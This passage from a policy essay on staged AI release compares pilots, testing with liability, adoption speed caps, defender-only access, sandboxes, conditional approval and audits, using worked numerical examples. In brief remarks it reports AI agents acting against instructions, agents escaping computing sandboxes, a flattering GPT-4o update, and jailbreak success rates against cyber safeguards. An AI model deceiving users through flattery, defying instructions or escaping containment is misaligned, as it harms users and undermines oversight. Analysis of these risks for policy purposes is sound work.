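Gans is also more cautious when nobody can reverse adoption. In the example, he would not release the tool at all if the chance of harm were 20%. At 10%, his payoffs imply releasing it to about 64% of people at first, and to everyone else only if no harm appeared. That is a form of gradual adoption, so his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is mostly about tools that a government can withdraw and harms that a laboratory can't find.

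A summary of Gans's work on the website of the journal Economic Policy lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. That is a fair description, but deployment won't necessarily reveal these harms quickly, as the dispute over young workers' jobs shows. In the example, the value of full release would fall from 2 to −5 if it revealed only half of all harmful tools by the end of the first period.

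The assumption that we can learn about dangers in the lab holds better for cyberattacks, as the tests of Mythos Preview showed. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait is therefore strongest for dangers that evaluators can provoke in a test, while Gans's advice to release is strongest for slow social effects that society can still reverse. But a single general-purpose model can pose both kinds of danger.

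### Testing and liability together

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans mostly ask how fast adoption should be. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles focus on how to get a developer to choose the right speed when it may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. They find that compulsory testing and liability each have a weakness that the other can correct.

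To see why, suppose that in the earlier example the developer receives the whole benefit of 10 as revenue, other people suffer the harm, and a court can't make the developer pay more than its revenue for the period. After a full release, the developer expects to pay 0.2 × 10 = 2 in the first period, which leaves it 8. It expects another 8 in the second period, for a total of 16. The 10% pilot would earn it only 0.8 + 8 = 8.8. It will therefore choose the full release, although the pilot is worth 7.4 to society and the full release only 2.

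A compulsory pilot removes that choice. Once the pilot has revealed a harm of 80, even limited liability is enough to stop the developer from selling, because it would have to hand over everything it earned. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining compulsory pilots with limited liability works as well as possible whenever testing is worthwhile, even if the developer doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. Approval alone doesn't work as well, because a developer that bears little of the harm would still design riskier products than society wants.

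They admit that testing every product delays some that are safe enough to release at once, but consider this a minor drawback because a test usually takes up little of a product's life. That is less true of AI models. A three-month test would have taken up about a seventh of GPT-4o's 21 months in ChatGPT.

In the May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) change their recommendation. They now assume that developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than the regulator does. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 2%, not 20%, it would expect to pay only 1.6 after a full release, even if it had to pay for all the harm, and would go ahead. A regulator could tax the expected harm in advance, but the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and the developer would pretend to be worried to pay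 less.

They therefore recommend that the regulator require a limited test when the risk is uncertain enough, then decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. They say Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 was such a test. The release is a good example of a company limiting access to learn about a danger, but Anthropic chose the partners and could end the restriction when it liked.

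The chance of learning from a test also rises faster at first in this version than in Gans's model. For example, suppose a pilot's chance of producing an answer equals the square root of its share of users. A 10% pilot then succeeds about 32% of the time and is worth roughly −0.6 + 0.32 × 8 = 1.9. The best pilot covers about 44% of users and is worth 2.7. The right size for a pilot therefore depends on how quickly a small group reveals the harm. Developers and regulators can partly learn this from earlier products.

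Two assumptions favour the regulator in these results. Guerreiro and colleagues judge success by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so they don't count what is lost when the regulator is too pessimistic. They also treat an irreversible release as a single decision to allow or forbid the product. This leaves out waiting for better laboratory evidence, which Arrow and Fisher would have considered first.

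### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. A company learns by expanding its technology and also as time passes. The two can depend on each other, since some side effects become visible only when enough people have used a technology for long enough. The company can stop expanding but can't undo what it has already done.

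Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how far the technology may expand by each date and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and knew only what it knows now. The company may go more slowly but not faster. The company has more to gain from expansion than society does, or less to lose, so if it chooses to go slowly, it has probably seen something worrying or expects to learn something useful. The regulator benefits from that caution without needing to know the reason.

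They prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however strongly it prefers to expand. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never want to abandon later. But the proof doesn't cover mistakes by the regulator, which still needs a sensible estimate of the danger and a way to measure the company's expansion and enforce the cap. The regulator could count a chatbot's users, but nobody can count every use of a model with open weights.

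A slower pace can also give people time to reduce a danger, for example through safety research or new vaccines. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when this is possible. It is hard to predict how much safety research would achieve in that time, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses this problem.

### What the models leave out

**Unknown probabilities.** Someone has to supply the chance of harm, and the answer can change completely with small differences in it. This table repeats the worked example with other probabilities:

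| Chance of harm | Full release, withdrawn if harmful | Release nobody can withdraw | Waiting for a perfect test | 10% pilot that reveals any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 11 | 4 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 2 | −12 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 40% | −16 | −44 | 6 | 3.8 |

Experts disagree about the dangers of AI by much more than the difference between 10% and 40%. The pilot and the test are the safest choices for someone who doesn't know which row applies, because they never lose on average and are never far below the best result. But this advantage disappears if the test is poor or the pilot alone can cause the full harm.

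Whether to wait depends partly on who suffers the harm, because a release can have a positive total value while one group gains a lot at another's expense. When full release with withdrawal is worth 2 in total, users and the developer gain 18 on average over the two periods, while the victims lose 16. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a government could redistribute the gains with payments, but no payment can make up for a death.

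The sums also treat a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size. Acemoglu and Lensman do this too, but they note the economist Charles Jones's finding that the answer can depend greatly on how much people dislike risk. And after a catastrophe that killed most of the population, there would be no second period in which to use what people had learned.

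One developer's decision to wait is worth much less if a rival releases a similar tool anyway, because the developer gives up the benefit of releasing and the harm may occur regardless. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one developer, so their model doesn't capture this effect. The race model described earlier suggests that developers will find it hard to wait unless a rule makes their rivals wait too. Even a well-designed pilot could set off a race, because it shows competitors what is possible.

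The value of 2 for full release assumes that the government discovers the harm and immediately withdraws the tool. By then, lock-in may have made withdrawal difficult, and the developer will have revenue to defend. Many users may also sincerely disagree that the tool is harmful, especially if the evidence is statistical and their own experience has been good.

If *r* is the chance that use reveals the harm in time, and *w* is the chance that the government then manages to withdraw the tool, full release is worth

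2 − 14 × (1 − r × w)

Full release breaks even only if *r* × *w* is at least six-sevenths, or about 86%. Suppose use reveals nine in ten harmful tools and the government withdraws nine in ten of those. Then *r* × *w* is only 81%, and full release is slightly worse than never releasing the tool. If use always reveals the harm but withdrawal works only half the time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the release is worth −5.

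Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid part of this problem because their regulator only has to stop further expansion and never has to take a tool away from people who already use it. That should be easier politically, but a regulator that refuses to raise a cap will still face a company that has already paid for its computing and customers who are waiting for access.

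## Which arrangements allow learning from use while keeping the power to stop?

Releasing a risky tool to learn from its use works only if people notice any harm and someone can then withdraw the tool. Governments and companies have tried several arrangements that might make both more likely. The questions about each are what evidence it produces, who sees it, who can stop the system, and how the arrangement fails.

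### A head start for defenders

A developer can first release a dangerous model only to people who will use it for defence. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. The organisations used the model through Anthropic's own service or a large cloud provider, so they never held the weights and Anthropic could end their access.

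According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders can't check most of this yet, because publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

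Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. If that rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be real and serious.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers, often volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. By contrast, businesses that used another Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

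In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It may have finished work on the safeguards in between, since its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of testing with the American and British governments and others. Still, Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

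OpenAI restricted certain uses of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, at the September launch, OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days but to let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber abilities.

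This lets far more people benefit from the model, but the safeguards have to work against anyone with an account. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51%

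A real attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and account monitoring, so this doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. But a criminal outside Project Glasswing couldn't even make an attempt on Mythos Preview without stealing access.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models had refused requests from many of them. In response, OpenAI's Daybreak programme offered two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provided GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer cyber filters, and Daybreak Red provided a specialised model that can check whether an exploit works.

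OpenAI chooses who gets this access, and Fortune (2026) reports that it considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. This may tempt it to approve a large customer before a small hospital, though nobody has shown that it does. Leaving the choice to officials also has difficulties. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company said such a process should not become the long-term default.

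### How long the head start lasts

Limited access protects people only until attackers get an equally capable model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when experts can see what criminals will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when criminals can do it. Toner wants defenders to use that time to prepare.

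She doesn't think governments can keep a dangerous ability scarce indefinitely. The best model costs more to build each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls. Governments can watch the most advanced developers by concentrating on a few enormous computing centres, but to stop anyone from building a model able to help a novice attack the power grid, they would have to watch more and more computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

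The buffer lasts roughly as long as open-weight models trail the best ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model or monitor its users. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months, and AISI puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from early April, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's estimate was longer. In June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and not all of them would publish the weights.

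These lags are averages from earlier models, so a particular ability could spread faster or more slowly. If the averages hold, the repairs would still be hard to finish in time. Maintainers would have to fix about 225 serious flaws a week to repair all 3,900 in four months, or about 130 a week to do it in seven. By late May they had fixed only 75 in total. Users then have to install the repairs, and the repairs themselves can show attackers where the flaws were.

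Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of an open model, or researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier. If a test gave defenders six months' warning before any model had the ability, they would gain those six months without anyone restricting a release. Defenders get no such warning if a company sees the ability in an internal model and tells no one.

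Toner's examples of preparation for biological attacks include storing protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm a given ability does once it has spread, because controlling who has it gets harder as the number of developers grows.

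Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. If a developer's newest model acts against its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did, having that model before anyone else is no protection.

### Trials under a regulator

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tries a product on real customers, usually under relaxed rules. It is different from the closed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that AI agents have escaped. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, for new financial technology.

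*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's sandbox works. A firm applies with a testing plan and must show that its product is a real innovation that would benefit British consumers. It also needs safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them. If the FCA accepts the firm, a case officer helps design the trial. The firm then tests the product in a limited market for six months under a restricted authorisation, reporting to the FCA throughout. At the end, it submits a final report and often applies for permanent authorisation.

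The FCA therefore gets evidence from real customers while few of them are exposed, and it can refuse permission to expand. But Cornelli and colleagues measured whether the sandbox helped firms raise money, not how well it served the regulator. They compared firms that entered early with those that entered later, and with similar firms that never entered. Entry increased the average amount firms raised by about 15%, or $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital by 50%. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, the paper's 2023 revision, adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

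None of these results is evidence of safety. Investors care whether a firm will make money, and a loan app that misleads its customers may be very profitable. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, so much of the money probably arrived before the FCA had a final report. Cornelli and colleagues think investors treated entry as a certificate of quality. If customers did the same, they might trust a product that had not yet passed its trial. The 2020 paper says it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

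There is even less evidence about AI sandboxes. The AI Act gave every EU country until August 2026 to open one, and the Omnibus then allowed more time. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a trial in 2025. The main public result was guidance on how to comply with the Act, which is useful to companies but isn't evidence of whether the systems harmed anyone.

A trial in Utah could reveal more about safety. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could work without them. Suppose they found no serious errors. The highest error rate that would still be reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

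1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

or about one renewal in 84. The review could therefore expose a badly designed system, but somebody would have to keep checking samples to find rarer mistakes.

A sandbox suits this kind of product because the product has a single use and the state can limit where it operates. A company could also test ChatGPT as a prescribing tool in a sandbox, but regulators would learn little from the trial about how ChatGPT affects lonely teenagers or how it could be used in cyberattacks.

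### Approval with conditions

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a measure, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a benefit. The company usually has to run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial doesn't confirm this, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Withdrawing approval may take years, even when a regulator has the evidence and the legal power to act. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. Results from a second trial, reported in 2019, showed that it didn't work, but the company contested the withdrawal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require companies to start a second trial before approval.

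Medical-device law is more relevant to AI because it allows for software that changes. A device maker can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result the software must achieve, and assesses the risks.

For example, the maker of a program that detects eye disease in photographs might plan to retrain it for new cameras. The FDA could agree in advance that each updated version must still find at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images. If an update passed, the maker could release it without another application. If the maker wanted the program to diagnose a different disease, the maker would have to apply again.

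A frontier developer could agree to a similar plan for routine updates. It might promise to test each update for sycophancy and for help with cyberattacks, and to restore the previous version if early users had problems. Releasing a newly trained model, or letting an existing one operate a computer by itself, would need a separate review. The plan would still miss faults nobody had thought to test for, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

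The plan for the eye program works because the program has a known purpose. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to set a required result for each, so the conditions would have to focus on a few severe dangers. Someone also has to monitor the model after its release. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it acknowledges that it has lost goodwill with customers as a result. Conditional approval makes little sense for open weights because nobody can recall them.

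The agreement that ended the US export controls in June resembled conditional approval. But the terms The Indian Express reported did not require the models to keep passing a test, and they named no finding that would automatically restore the controls.

### Reports, audits, evaluators and insurance

Governments can add other instruments to any of these arrangements. Most of them produce information but give nobody the power to stop a model.

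| Instrument | Evidence it produces | Who sees it | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Accounts of harm and near misses | A regulator, and sometimes the public | A regulator, if another law allows it |
| Independent audit | Whether a safety plan is adequate and the company follows it | The company, and a regulator or the public if the law requires it | A regulator, if another law allows it |
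| Embedded evaluators | What a company knows about its models, including unreleased ones | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | The company |
| Compulsory insurance | A price for the risk, and records of claims | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover |

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially through a system run by NASA, the US space agency. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to be candid. AI developers have less incentive to report incidents. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and companies will probably leave others unreported if the law doesn't make clear which events count.

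Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the others broke it. The city could have learned more by first requiring every employer to say which tools it used.

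An auditor may also want to please the company that pays it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but AI evaluation has no such rule. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

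METR's work at Anthropic is the main test so far of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets METR see much of this information and publish conclusions.

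Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was removed.

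This access allowed METR to produce its November report on Anthropic's internal models, though the report was heavily redacted. METR can warn the public about a model but has no power to delay it.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report could help someone make a weapon, but a government official could read such a report without publishing it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes this pilot will lead to the full access that Altman promised.

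Insurance provides money for victims and gives someone outside the company a financial reason to examine the risk. It addresses Shavell's worry about companies that can't pay, but only up to the policy's limit. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the late 1950s. Each site now has $500 million in cover, and the operators together must contribute to the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The system paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has never faced a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and reactors also need a licence, so we can't tell how much the insurance itself has improved safety.

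Insurers have little experience to draw on in pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Doctronic did get malpractice cover for its prescribing system, but that was probably easier because insurers already understand losses from wrong prescriptions.

### Prepare now, restrict later

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue that governments should quickly build the capacity to regulate advanced AI but avoid most restrictive rules for now. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what form it will take. They expect that governments will eventually have to oversee such a technology, if only because of its military uses. They say it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways to handle information,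 so a government that waits for certainty would have to improvise.

They recommend that companies report sensitive information to a federal agency and publish the rest, and that auditors check both the safety plans and whether companies follow them. They think this would be a very small burden on developers. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

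Winter and Bullock also propose better protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves catastrophic risk, but an engineer in another department may also notice a danger. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They also want government security standards to help companies protect their model weights, and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

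The plan is radical because of its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost if it helped with the most important invention in history. This is a reasonable argument for spending more, but it is less helpful for choosing between measures, since there are few qualified evaluators and each can do only one job at a time.

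Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a government could use to entrench itself or punish a company it dislikes. That is a serious concern, but under their plan officials might know that a model is dangerous and still need a new law to stop it, or have to use an old one that fits badly. Officials used such an old law in the June order against Anthropic, two months after the essay. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might act harshly or incompetently.

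Critics can therefore object that building capacity becomes a respectable way to delay, since there will always be another model to study. Companies also have good reason to support a plan that requires mostly paperwork from them. A reader of Bullock's shorter version (2026) in the newsletter AI Frontiers wrote that deciding when to use the capacity is the harder problem. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs, but they don't propose a condition. They admit that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

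Winter and Bullock have good reason to be wary of fixed conditions. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. They would let an agency update such definitions, because amending a law takes much longer.

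But the information gathered under their plan is valuable only if it can change what a government does. If legislators haven't agreed beforehand how to respond to any of the findings, they will have to start negotiating when a dangerous model appears, and the adaptation buffer could end before they finish.

### Triggers and review dates

A legislature could guard against this by fixing the response in law and letting an agency revise the test that triggers it. For example, a law could restrict a model to approved defenders for 90 days if it takes over a practice network like AISI's in at least three of ten attempts. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would avoid the restriction by luck 38% of the time.

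The agency could lower the trigger to one success in ten attempts. That would catch the same model 97% of the time, but it would also catch 65% of models with a true success rate of only 10%. Running more attempts works better. With 50 attempts and a trigger of ten successes, the rule would catch the more dangerous model about 96% of the time and the model with the 10% rate only about 2%.

The rule would also have to say how much computing the model gets in the test, since no model completed AISI's network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Someone other than the developer should run the test, whereas Anthropic tests its own models against its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Open-weight models have to be tested before their weights are published.

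A review date can stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so inaction is the most likely outcome. A 90-day restriction on a model should probably end unless the agency publishes evidence for extending it, because users lose some benefit every day it lasts. Duties to report incidents and admit auditors are much less of a burden and should continue until Congress repeals them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have let its transparency and audit duties expire after three years, which could have cut off new evidence just as Congress had to decide what to do next.
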